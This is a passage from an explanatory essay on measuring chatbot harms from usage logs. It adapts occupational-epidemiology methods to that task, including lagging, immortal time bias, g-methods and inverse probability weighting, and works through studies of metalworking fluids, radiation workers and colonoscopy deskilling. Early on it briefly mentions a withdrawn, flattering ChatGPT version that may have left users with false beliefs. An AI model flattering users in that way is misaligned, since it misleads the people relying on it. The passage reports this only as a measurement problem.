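Many people also use several products. If someone uses one chatbot for an hour a day and another for five minutes, the second provider classes them as a light user. Any harm they suffer then raises the rate of harm among that provider's light users, which makes heavy use of its product look safer by comparison.

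Providers also replace their models, so someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have used several different systems. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT after about a week. If that version left some people with lasting false beliefs, a study that measured only their total months of use could not distinguish that week from their use of other versions.

Industrial materials change too. Costello and colleagues studied metalworking fluids. Makers had begun removing some suspected carcinogens from these fluids in the 1950s, and concentrations in the air also fell sharply over the following decades. The researchers combined air measurements from the 1980s with older industrial records to estimate each worker's exposure in earlier years. An AI provider could similarly record which model produced each answer and keep old models available for testing.

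These losses multiply. Suppose 30% of the original users remain, 80% of those still have their original account, and the provider has kept the early conversations of half of that group. Only 12% of the original users would then have a record linking their first months of use to a harm at month 24.

### Lagging

Occupational epidemiologists often deal with latency by lagging exposure, which means ignoring the most recent years of it. For a lag of L years:

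lagged exposure at time t = total exposure up to time t − L

An analyst chooses the lag L, calculates each person's lagged exposure at every age, and compares disease rates between people with high and low totals. *Mortality study of civilian employees exposed to contaminated drinking water* used this method at Camp Lejeune, a US Marine Corps base. With a 10-year lag, the study classified a 29-year-old by where they had worked at 19. If they had not yet started work at 19, their year at age 29 went into a separate group.

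Researchers lag exposure to exclude any that is too recent to have caused the disease, and to reduce the healthy worker survivor effect. Suppose two men start at a factory aged 25. One leaves in poor health at 50, and the other is still working there at 60. By the age of 60, the healthier man has 35 years of exposure and the other has 25. With a 10-year lag, which leaves out the most recent 10 years, both have 25. But if the first man had left at 40, he would have 15 years of lagged exposure and the healthier man would still have 25. Lagging removes the survivor effect only if people in poor health leave during the lag period.

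Lagging assumes that recent exposure does no harm and that the same lag suits everyone. *Lifetime exposure to rubber dusts, fumes and N-nitrosamines and cancer mortality* used a 15-year lag for all cancers in British rubber workers, though it acknowledged that blood cancers generally take less time to develop. *Latency analysis in occupational epidemiology* (Checkoway, Pearce and colleagues, 1990) treats lagging as a special case of weighting exposure by how long ago it occurred. A lag gives recent years a weight of 0 and all earlier years a weight of 1. A time window counts only exposure within a limited period, such as 10 to 20 years before the disease. Neither method shows which weights are right.

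*Radon exposure and risk of cerebrovascular disease* describes two common ways to choose a lag from several candidates. One takes the lag that gives the largest effect, and the other takes the lag that best fits the data. Choosing the largest effect tends to exaggerate the harm, because chance will make some lags look worse than others. The choice of lag can also decide a study's conclusion. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, objects that a reported link between diesel exhaust and lung cancer depended on a 15-year lag. In the best-fitting models, the trend had a p-value of 0.002 with the lag and 0.09 without it. Leaving out the last 15 years of exposure may have revealed a real effect that irrelevant recent exposure had diluted, or the researchers may have found a pattern by trying several models.

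Costello and colleagues used a 21-year lag in their study of cancer deaths among autoworkers, partly because cancer takes years to develop and partly because their data were limited. Their work histories ended by 1995 but they counted deaths until 2015, so a much shorter lag would have required exposure records they did not have. The lag can hide harm from faster cancers. A man who began work in 1970 and died of leukaemia in 1985 would count as unexposed, despite up to 15 years of contact with the fluids. The researchers acknowledge that the lag may weaken their results for cancers with shorter latency, and that it cannot correct for workers who left more than 21 years before they died.

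For AI, a long lag would discard most of the data. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly US chatbot users rose about sevenfold during 2024 and 2025. With a 24-month lag, an analysis at the end of 2025 would therefore count roughly six in seven users as unexposed. It would also measure the effects of models that companies had largely replaced.

Researchers cannot yet learn from experience how long a lag to allow between use and harm. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so no harm from it observed by December 2026 could have taken more than about four years to appear. The harms observed so far will tend to be those that appear quickly, so their average latency will underestimate how long the others take.

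A short lag is more useful when a harm increases use. Suppose someone withdraws from friends in March, doubles their chatbot use in April and reports being isolated in a survey in September. Without a lag, analysts would count the five months of heavy use as a possible cause of the withdrawal, even though the withdrawal came first. A six-month lag would exclude those months. Analysts should report results for several lags chosen in advance, because a link that appears with only one of them is weak evidence.

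Whatever lag the analyst chooses, it cannot recover the missing outcomes of former users.

### Restricting the analysis by follow-up time

Another remedy is to analyse only people followed for a minimum time, such as 15 years after hiring, and to count cases and years at risk only from that point. This removes the early years, when new workers are unusually healthy and a slow disease could not yet have appeared.

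The method assumes that few harms occur before the minimum, and that exposure affects the remaining people as it affects those dropped. The second assumption fails if exposure has already removed the most susceptible people. Iwagami, Ishimaru and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, illustrate this with a small trial of a leukaemia drug. Thirteen of the 21 untreated patients had relapsed by week 10, compared with 5 of the 21 treated patients. The hazard ratio for relapse was 0.28 before week 10 and 0.16 after it. Iwagami and colleagues warn against reading the later ratio as the drug's effect, even though the groups may have been alike at the start. It compares only patients who had not yet relapsed, and relapse had removed many more patients from the untreated group. With so few patients, the two ratios could also differ by chance.

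Restricting an analysis to people with long follow-up works much worse on usage logs than on factory records. Researchers can follow a worker for 15 years even if the worker quits after two, so the restriction need not exclude people who quit. In a usage log, follow-up ends when use ends, so requiring 24 months of follow-up means requiring 24 months of use. An analyst who imposes this requirement deliberately creates left truncation, and if 5% of users leave each month, it discards 71% of the people who started. Any users who were harmed by the product and left before 24 months would be among those discarded.

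Restriction is safer if a provider enrols people when they join and keeps contacting them after they leave. The provider could then limit an analysis of slow harms to everyone who joined at least two years ago, including former users. This is safer because people's later health cannot affect when they joined.

### Immortal time

Immortal time bias is the error of counting time in which the harm could not have occurred. It often arises when an analyst defines a group by something that happens later. For example, a person must remain a user for a certain time to be counted in a group of long-term users.

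Suppose 10,000 people join a service, and every month 1% of the remaining users have a crisis and quit while another 5% leave for unrelated reasons. Length of use has no effect on anyone's risk. After two years, the company compares the 4,759 people who stayed for at least 12 months with everyone else, and counts each person's time from the day they joined:

| Group | Months of use counted | Crises | Monthly rate |
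|---|---|---|---|
| Used it for at least 12 months | 98,680 | 416 | 0.42% |
| Left within 12 months | 30,237 | 873 | 2.89% |

More than half of long-tenure users' counted time, 57,110 months, comes from their first year, when they could not have had a crisis, because anyone who had one would have quit and ended up in the other group. Counting that time lowers their apparent risk, which is one-seventh that of the others.

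The remedy is to split each person's time at the moment their status changes. Everyone's first 12 months count as short tenure, and only later months count as long tenure:

| Period of use | Months of use counted | Crises | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 87,347 | 873 | 1.00% |
| After 12 months | 41,570 | 416 | 1.00% |

In their tutorial, Iwagami and colleagues apply the same method to 137 leukaemia patients who received bone marrow transplants, some of whom later developed a complication. Patients had to survive long enough to develop it, so the analysis counts each patient's days before the complication as time without it.

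Costello and colleagues similarly avoided immortal time by leaving out the three years that workers had to be on the job before they could enter the study. Depletion of susceptibles could still lower the rate after 12 months, even when time is split correctly.

### The Polish endoscopists

Hospitals have provided some of the best data on loss of skill, because they record how doctors perform both with and without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. The centres were in a trial that switched AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it and could not choose which ones, unlike the software developers who withheld tasks from METR's experiment.

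The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. This rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

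The patients differed between the two periods, but the recorded differences explain little of the fall in adenoma detection. The median age dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had fallen by five percentage points, detection would have fallen by about one point. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection by about half a point. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

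Unrecorded differences are a bigger concern. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, of which 734 used AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the study did not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The study did not include centres without AI over the same months, which would have helped to show the effect of the suspension.

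The fall was largest at centres with high initial rates, so part of it could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

If the decline was real, a trial that compares AI-assisted work with unaided work by doctors who already use AI may overstate the benefit of AI. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, which suggests a benefit, but both rates were below the 28.4% they had achieved before.

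van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may redirect their attention when AI takes over part of a task. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

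Other studies have not found a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not fall, and doctors who started with high rates improved. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, so a stable rate could hide some loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

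A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 tested whether any loss persists after AI is removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
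|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss may be temporary.

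The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

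The Polish study also included only doctors who performed colonoscopies in both of its periods, and the Norwegian analysis covers only those who took part in all three of its periods. Either study would have missed a doctor who had come to rely on AI and moved to a clinic where it was always on.

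## Methods that model why people leave

Analysts can still get the right answer from a study that loses people if they know enough about why those people left. The g-methods, the first of which James Robins published in 1986, model departures or exposure over time. They can succeed where ordinary regression fails, but they require data that employers often lack and AI providers have only part of.

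### Why adjusting for "still active" fails

To account for people leaving, an analyst might add a regression variable for whether each person is still employed or still active on an app. This biases the estimate when past exposure affects who leaves.

Suppose 1,000 people start as heavy users of a chatbot and 1,000 as light users, and half of each group is frail and half robust. The chatbot is harmless, so over a year 40% of frail people and 10% of robust people have a breakdown, however much they use it. Heavy use is expensive, which makes both frail and robust people more likely to quit. Among light users, 50% of the frail and 10% of the robust quit, compared with 90% and 50% among heavy users.

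| Breakdowns | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Among those still active | 145 of 700 (20.7%) | 45 of 300 (15.0%) |
| Among those who quit | 105 of 300 (35.0%) | 205 of 700 (29.3%) |
| Among everyone | 250 of 1,000 (25.0%) | 250 of 1,000 (25.0%) |

Heavy use looks protective among active users and among those who quit, although it makes no difference overall. Many heavy users quit because of the cost, while light users who quit are mostly frail. The share of frail people therefore differs between heavy and light users, both among those who stay and among those who quit.

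Ignoring status causes a different error. People who quit have no later use, and 31% of them have a breakdown, compared with 19% of those who stay, so continuing to use the chatbot also looks protective. The analyst has to adjust for status to estimate the effect of later use, but this distorts the estimated effect of early use, so a single regression on total use cannot estimate both effects correctly.

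Measuring frailty would solve the problem here because frailty never changes. In practice, a user's distress can depend on earlier use. Heavy use in January might cause distress in February, which might reduce use in March. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* calls this treatment-confounder feedback, and Garcia and colleagues tested for it with their three conditions. Holding distress fixed would remove part of the effect of use and could create a false link, as adjusting for employment status does in a factory study.

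Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, show the size of the error in an invented study of a million HIV patients. Patients could receive treatment at two points, and doctors measured the virus in their blood between the two. The true effect of being treated both times was a rise of 50 in the count of an immune cell. Regression gave an estimate of 60.9 without adjustment for the virus measurement and 42.6 with it. All three g-methods gave 50.0.

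### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting makes people who stayed stand in for similar people who left. Each person who stayed gets a weight:

weight = 1 / P(stayed | characteristics)

Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot and 50 of them are distressed. Only 10 of the distressed users stay, and 5 of those come to harm. Of the other 50 users, 40 stay and 2 come to harm.

| | Started | Stayed | Harmed | Weight | Weighted users | Weighted harmed |
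|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Others | 50 | 40 | 2 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 7 | | 100 | 27.5 |

The rate among stayers is 7 out of 50, or 14%. Weighting raises it to 27.5% by restoring distressed users to half of the total, their share at the start.

In a study that lasts many months, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Among people still active each month, model the chance of staying for another month, given their distress, past use and anything else that predicts leaving.
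2. Multiply each person's monthly chances together and divide 1 by the result. Someone with an 80% chance of staying in the first month and a 50% chance in the second gets a weight of 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5.
3. Calculate the harm rate in the weighted data.

The same idea can compare heavy with light use. The analyst weights each person by the inverse of the probability of their actual level of use. In the weighted data, distress no longer predicts use, so the analyst can compare heavy and light users without holding distress fixed. Analysts often replace the 1 in the numerator with an overall probability to keep a few people from receiving enormous weights. In the example, this halves both weights and leaves the answer at 27.5%.

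Weighting can also correct for people who stay because of a harm. If lonely people are more likely both to stay and to become dependent, they receive smaller weights than other users, and the estimated rate of dependence falls.

All of this assumes conditional exchangeability, meaning that people who left had the same risk as people who stayed with the same recorded characteristics. In the example, 40 distressed users left, and the weighting implies that half of them would have come to harm had they stayed. If 70% would have, the correct answer is 35.5%. The data on people who stayed would not reveal the error. The Heckman correction is designed to allow for such unmeasured differences, but it relies on other assumptions.

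### The risk if nobody had left

The 27.5% is an estimate of what would have happened if all 100 people had kept using the chatbot. It doesn't describe what happened to the 50 who quit, because their exposure ended when they left.

Weighting implies that 20.5 of the 50 people who quit would have come to harm if they had stayed. If quitting halved their risk, about 10 of them would have come to harm, and the total among all 100 starters would be about 17 rather than 27.5. If quitting instead deprived people of support they needed, the total could be higher than 27.5.

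These two estimands can differ greatly. In *Contrasting causal effects of workplace interventions*, Izano, Brown and colleagues (2018) simulated 500 cohorts of 50,000 workers. A harmful exposure could make susceptible workers ill, and ill workers could then quit. Exposure raised the risk of disease by 42 percentage points if everyone had to stay for 20 years, but by only 7 points if ill workers could leave.

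The increase with leaving allowed depended heavily on when workers left. It was 32 points when workers stayed for ten years after first falling ill, because most of the damage had happened before they left, but 5 points when susceptible workers could fall ill only in their first year and so left early.

When people can leave, a more dangerous exposure can look safer than a less dangerous one. *The Healthy Worker Survivor Effect* (Brown, Picciotto and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an irritant that drives workers out before they accumulate much exposure. The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose version X harms 10% of people who use it for a year, but is so unpleasant that 80% quit at once, unharmed. Version Y harms 5% of people who use it for a year, and 20% quit at once, unharmed. Version X then harms 2% of the people who try it and version Y harms 4%, although X is twice as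 dangerous to anyone who keeps using it.

The right estimand depends on the decision. US law requires the workplace safety regulator to protect employees who are exposed for their whole working lives, so its risk assessments usually assume 45 years of exposure, as Izano and colleagues note. A company that wants to know how many of last year's new users it harmed needs to estimate the risk when users are free to leave. Weighted usage data are not enough for this, because the company also needs to know what happened to people after they quit.

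### The g-formula

The g-formula predicts what would happen under a chosen pattern of exposure. For two months of use, with distress measured in between, it is:

risk if everyone used heavily = sum over levels of distress of P(harm | heavy use in both months, distress) × P(distress | heavy use in month one)

Suppose 40% of people who use a chatbot heavily in month one become distressed. Among those who keep using it heavily, 30% of the distressed and 10% of the others come to harm. The risk with heavy use throughout is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. Of people who use it lightly in month one, 20% become distressed. Among those who keep using it lightly, 20% of the distressed and 5% of the others come to harm. The risk with light use throughout is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, so heavy use adds 10 percentage points to the risk of harm.

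Looking only at people who used the chatbot heavily in both months would understate the 18% risk. If a quarter of distressed heavy users kept up their use, compared with three-quarters of the others, the rate among those who continued would be 13.6%. Comparing heavy and light users with the same level of distress would also understate the effect of heavy use, because it leaves out the extra distress that heavy use caused. The difference in risk between heavy and light use is 10 points among distressed people and 5 points among the rest, which would average 6.5 points if 30% of people were distressed.

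Real studies have too many variables and time points for such sums. *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* describes the usual procedure. Analysts fit models that predict each changing characteristic and the outcome from everything that came before. They then simulate a large population month by month, setting exposure to the level they want to study, and average the outcomes. To measure uncertainty, they repeat the whole process on resampled data.

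For the 100 chatbot users, the g-formula gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%, the same as weighting. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* shows that the two formulas are equivalent in general. Their results can differ in practice because weighting relies on a good model of who stays or who is exposed, while the g-formula relies on a good model of every changing characteristic. According to *Comparing the effectiveness of multiple dynamic treatment strategies using target trial emulation*, the g-formula is especially sensitive to a badly chosen model.

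The g-formula can also estimate the risk when people are free to leave, if the analyst models departures and has data on what happened after people left. Brown and colleagues describe a study that used the method to estimate how many copper smelter workers would have died under different arsenic limits if they could still quit.

### G-estimation of structural nested models

G-estimation starts from a guess about the effect of exposure, removes that effect from the data, and checks whether the guess was right. The model that links exposure to outcome is "structural" because it describes cause and effect, and "nested" because it treats each period's exposure separately, given everything before it. For one period:

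outcome without exposure in this period = observed outcome − ψ × exposure in this period

ψ (psi) stands for the unknown effect. If people with the same history differ in exposure for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared without it, then their average outcome without exposure should be the same whatever exposure they had. The correct ψ is the value that makes these averages equal.

Take a loneliness score from 0 to 100 and two months of chatbot use. The analyst works backwards:

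1. Compare people with the same use in month one and the same distress afterwards. Suppose heavy users in month two average 62 and light users 56. If ψ is 10, heavy users would have scored 52 without heavy use, which is too low. If ψ is 6, both groups score 56, so the effect of heavy use in month two is 6 points.
2. Subtract 6 points from the score of everyone who was a heavy user in month two.
3. Compare these corrected scores by use in month one, without holding later distress fixed. If heavy users average 58 and light users 54, the effect of heavy use in month one is 4 points.

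Heavy use in both months therefore adds 10 points. The 4 points from month one include any loneliness that early use caused through distress. Ordinary adjustment would have removed that part from the estimate.

For deaths, analysts usually model survival time:

survival time if never exposed = sum over years lived of e^(ψ × exposure that year)

Exposure is 1 in an exposed year and 0 otherwise. An unexposed year counts as one year, and if ψ is positive, an exposed year counts as more than one year, because the worker would have lived longer without the exposure.

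G-estimation has an advantage over weighting when researchers follow people after they leave. Former workers cannot be exposed at the plant, so no weight can make them represent people who left and were still exposed. G-estimation predicts exposure only in years when a person was at work, but uses survival time from the whole of follow-up. As Brown and colleagues explain, it requires the extra assumption that exposure after leaving would have had the same effect as exposure on the job.

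### G-estimation among autoworkers

Occupational researchers first used g-estimation successfully to correct for the healthy worker effect 26 years after Robins published the first g-method. *A Comparison of Standard Methods With G-estimation of Accelerated Failure-time Models* (Chevrier, Picciotto and Eisen, 2012) estimated the effect of five years of exposure to straight (oil-based) metalworking fluid on mortality among 38,747 workers from three General Motors plants in Michigan.

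They first used ordinary regression, then added the standard corrections one at a time. These included adjusting for employment status and restricting the analysis to people who had left work and been followed for more than 15 years. The table gives hazard ratios for five cancers.

| Cancer deaths | Ordinary regression | Adjusted for employment status | Only former workers, after 15 years | G-estimation |
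|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Prostate | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| Stomach | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Rectum | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| Colon | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The conventional remedies changed most estimates only slightly, and adjusting for time since hiring or time off work made almost no difference. G-estimation showed a clear increase for lung cancer (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.14) and prostate cancer (1.04 to 1.34), but the intervals for the other three cancers were consistent with no effect.

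The results for broader causes of death were more precise. G-estimation gave hazard ratios of 1.07 for all deaths, 1.15 for heart disease and 1.23 for chronic obstructive lung disease, where ordinary regression had suggested no harm or slight protection. For all deaths, ψ was 0.182, so each year of exposure used up e^0.182, or 1.20, years of the life a worker would otherwise have had, and five years of exposure shortened life by about one year.

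Nobody knows the true effect of the fluid, so a higher estimate may not be more accurate. Chevrier and colleagues caution that the two kinds of hazard ratio measure slightly different things. Ordinary regression compares workers who had different exposures, while g-estimation compares the whole workforce if exposed for five years with the same workforce if never exposed. The researchers also had little information on smoking and recorded exposure only as yes or no for each year.

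Simulations give better evidence that the difference reflects bias in ordinary regression, because the true effect is known. Chevrier and colleagues cite a simulation by Arrighi and Hertz-Picciotto in which a harmful exposure appeared protective in a conventional analysis and harmless after adjustment for employment status. The only unbiased analysis compared workers with the same history of employment and exposure, which is the comparison g-estimation is based on.

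The autoworker records made g-estimation more credible because they showed temporary time off work, which Chevrier and colleagues used as a stand-in for changes in health. A usage log has a similar record in the gaps between a person's sessions.

Researchers have also used this method to find harm in other industries. *A structural approach to address the healthy-worker survivor effect in occupational cohorts* applied a related model to 30,448 men in the US trucking industry. With the driving they actually did, their risk of dying from heart disease was 1.09 times what it would have been if none of them had ever driven long-haul. If all of them had driven long-haul for eight years, their risk would have been 1.20 times what it would have been with no long-haul driving.

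### When follow-up stops at the end of employment

Chevrier's team knew when former workers died, but a provider with only a usage log doesn't know this about former users. Picciotto, Brown and colleagues (2013) imposed the same limitation in *Healthy worker survivor bias* by discarding all data on what happened to the autoworkers after they left.

This removed 36% of the years of observation but 83% of the deaths, leaving 1,617 of 9,427. The average age at death was 49 for workers who died while still employed, compared with 62 for all deaths, so the shortened data contained few deaths in old age.

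The researchers applied g-estimation to both datasets. In the shortened dataset, they also used inverse probability weighting to correct for people leaving work.

| Hazard ratio for five years of exposure | Full follow-up | Follow-up ends with employment |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Heart disease | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 1.09 | 0.79 |

An exposure that appeared harmful with full follow-up appeared neutral or protective when follow-up was shortened. For deaths from all causes, the confidence interval with shortened follow-up was 0.83 to 1.06, which is below the estimate from full follow-up. Leaving out the weights that adjusted for people leaving barely changed the estimates for heart disease and cancer.

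Picciotto and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of health data. Their model of who left work included age, sex, race, plant, exposure and time off, but no symptoms or diagnoses. Among workers alike on these measures, those who left were probably sicker, so the weighting used healthier workers who stayed to represent sicker workers who left. Records of angina or an irregular heartbeat might have helped, since such conditions can cause someone to leave work and also indicate a risk of death.

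The comparison treats the full follow-up as the truth, although it may itself be biased. Some workers may have reduced their exposure by changing jobs within the plant or wearing protective equipment, which the analysis did not capture. Even so, both columns use the same workers and the same method of estimating the effect of exposure. The comparison shows that sophisticated analysis cannot make up for losing track of people when the data don't include why they left.

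### Radiation workers and the limits of the method

G-estimation corrects for the survivor effect but not for the healthy hire effect, which was strong among the South Korean medical radiation workers studied by Lee and colleagues. The study's g-estimates still largely avoid this effect because they compare the workers with one another.

The hire effect was much weaker for new cases of cancer than for deaths. Men had 10% fewer cancers than expected and women had 11% more. Better access to screening may explain some of the excess among women. Without thyroid cancer, which screening often detects, women's rate of solid tumours was 6% lower than expected.

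Lee's team chose g-estimation over weighting because workers could not be exposed after leaving. Among men, g-estimation raised the estimated hazard ratio for new cancers from 1.34 to 1.96, a smaller rise than for deaths. Among women, it gave a hazard ratio of 0.28 for cancer death, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.73. That would mean a small dose of radiation prevents almost three-quarters of cancer deaths among women, which is not plausible.

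Only 102 women in the cohort died of cancer, so the model had little data. Lee and colleagues suggest that healthy women often left for reasons such as childcare, which would reverse the usual survivor effect. However, g-estimation should account for departures by both healthy and unhealthy workers if its assumptions hold, and one of them may not have. For example, employment records ended in 2011, and the team assumed that everyone kept the same status until follow-up ended in 2018 or 2019. They also had no direct measure of workers' health.

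Few researchers in the field attempt any correction. Park, Yuk and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, reviewed 16 studies of medical radiation workers from the United States, South Korea and China. Three addressed survivor bias, all by adjusting for how long people had been employed. Park and colleagues consider this inadequate because length of employment can itself be a result of exposure, and the studies treated it as a fixed characteristic. None of the 16 used g-methods. (The review covered only studies that reported excess risks, so it did not count the g-estimation study by Lee's team, which shares two authors with it.)

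All 16 studies scored high on a standard checklist for radiation research, so a high score on such a checklist doesn't mean that a study has dealt with survivor bias. All of them also lagged exposure, but they did so because disease develops slowly, not to reduce survivor bias.

Park's team say researchers neglect g-methods because they are technically difficult and require repeated measurements of exposure, employment and health. AI providers employ many people with the technical skills, and their logs contain repeated measurements of use, but measurements of health are harder to get.

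### Measured reasons for leaving

Applications of g-methods to AI usage logs are hard to find. In related work, *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) studied how long people took to return to an assistant after a request. It used weights based on users' background attributes and treated people who had not yet returned as censored. Harm is harder to study than the paper's outcome, engagement, which a log records by definition.

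Studies of chatbots and well-being still tend to use ordinary regression. In their four-week trial, Fang and colleagues related loneliness at the end to average daily use, adjusting for loneliness at the start. If someone used ChatGPT more in the third week because they were lonely in the second, that adjustment would not separate cause from effect. Researchers could try to separate them by applying g-methods to weekly measurements of loneliness.

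To correct for departures, an analyst has to measure whatever makes people more likely both to leave and to come to harm. Chat logs can reveal more of these factors than employment records can. Picciotto's team knew a worker's plant and age but not whether the worker had chest pain, whereas a chatbot user may describe sleeplessness, panic or a quarrel with a partner in the week before they stop using the chatbot. Brown and colleagues review studies of aluminium workers in which researchers used a regularly updated health score in their weights. A provider could build a similar score from the text of conversations.

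Such a score would contain errors, which weaken the correction. Suppose a classifier flags a random half of the distressed users in the earlier example and no one else. Of the 25 flagged users, 5 stay, and 50% of those come to harm. Of the 75 unflagged users, 45 stay, and 10% of those come to harm. The weighted rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. This is closer to the correct 27.5% than the raw 14% is, but more than half of the error remains.

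Many reasons for leaving never appear in users' conversations. People who use a chatbot for programming may not mention their mood. Someone may stop because a relative took away their phone or because they went into hospital. Deleted conversations are also a problem, because people about to leave may be especially likely to delete them. A provider could calculate a distress score before deletion and keep only the score, though this raises privacy concerns.

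This assumption is therefore more plausible for a usage log than it was for the autoworkers' employment records, at least for people who confide in a chatbot, but it is weak for people who use one as a tool.

### Positivity

Weighting requires some people of every kind to remain under observation. If all 50 distressed users in the example had left, no remaining user could have represented them. If only one had stayed, that person would have had a weight of 50, and the estimated rate would have been 52.5% if they came to harm and 2.5% if they did not.

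Analysts often cap extreme weights, and Picciotto's team capped them at 20. Capping makes estimates more stable, but the people with the largest weights then represent too few of those who left, so some of the bias returns.

Large logs help when many users leave but some stay. If 99% of a provider's million severely distressed users leave, 10,000 remain who can be weighted to represent the rest. But when a whole group must leave, as minors did when Character.AI banned them, no one remains to represent them, however large the logs are. The analyst would have to estimate harm among adults only, or end the study at the ban.

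If researchers could follow people after they quit, weighting by exposure would fail, as it does for former factory workers, because a former user has no chance of heavy use of the product. G-estimation would suit such data better, but it would require assuming that continued use would have affected people who quit in the same way as people who stayed. That is doubtful if the people who quit did so because they were unusually sensitive.

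Former users may also have switched to a competing chatbot. An analysis that sets their use to zero would attribute harm from the new chatbot to the old one, or count it as harm that occurred without exposure.

### A well-defined exposure

G-methods also assume consistency, meaning that the outcome observed in someone with a given exposure is the outcome that exposure would produce in them. This requires the exposure to be much the same for everyone. Metalworking fluids came in different types, so Chevrier's team studied oil-based fluid and adjusted for the others.

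An hour with a chatbot is less uniform because the company can change the model. Suppose a version that the company has withdrawn harmed 5% of heavy users, and its replacement harms 1%. If half the data come from each version, a g-method might correctly estimate that heavy use harmed 3% overall. But heavy users of the replacement face a 1% risk.

Logs allow a narrower definition, such as hours of emotional conversation with a particular model. They record when each session took place and usually which model answered, whereas the autoworker study had one yes-or-no entry per year. Surveys are coarser still. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use only twice, about a year apart, and had to guess at use in between:

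use at an intermediate time = w × use at the start + (1 − w) × use at follow-up

They tried different values of w between 0 and 1, with added random error, but a straight line between two surveys cannot show a month of heavy use after a break-up, as a usage log can.

Positivity requires that every kind of user have some chance of each exposure being compared. This is harder to satisfy when exposure is defined narrowly, such as use of one particular model. Nobody could use a model before its release or after its withdrawal, so a comparison between models may also reflect differences between seasons or between early and late adopters. The comparison is sounder when a company offers two models at the same time, especially if it assigns users to them at random.

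Logs also show when each person started, so researchers can follow everyone from their first day and avoid left truncation, which g-methods do not correct. In one of the aluminium studies, only 38% of workers had joined after follow-up began. Restricting the analysis to them gave the strongest link between fine dust and heart disease. A provider could easily make the same restriction, although some people who open a new account have used the product before.

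### Outcomes after people leave

The biggest weakness of logs is their data on outcomes. When an outcome is visible during use, such as a message expressing suicidal intent, weighting can estimate how many people would have sent such a message within six months if nobody had quit. The estimate depends on how well the log records reasons for leaving, but the question makes sense and the outcome is at least in the data.

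A provider cannot learn from weighting how former users are doing, or whether quitting helped them. Weighting also fails when users are harmed and leave at the same time. Suppose 20 of 100 distressed users have a breakdown and never open the app again, while the other 80 stay and have no breakdown. Every outcome in the log is then "no breakdown", so the estimated breakdown rate is zero whatever weights the analyst applies.

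Employment records have less of this problem, because an employer usually learns when a current employee dies. Picciotto's team could still count 1,617 deaths after discarding everything that happened once people had left work. In a usage log, each of those deaths would look like an account that someone had stopped using.

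## Bounds and study designs for people who cannot be observed

When nobody has recorded why people left, weighting cannot recover what happened to them. An analyst can still calculate the highest and lowest possible harm rates, and can narrow that range by following up with some of the people who left.

### Worst-case bounds

The harm rate among all users is an average over those the analyst observes and those who are missing:

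true rate = share observed × rate among observed + share missing × rate among missing

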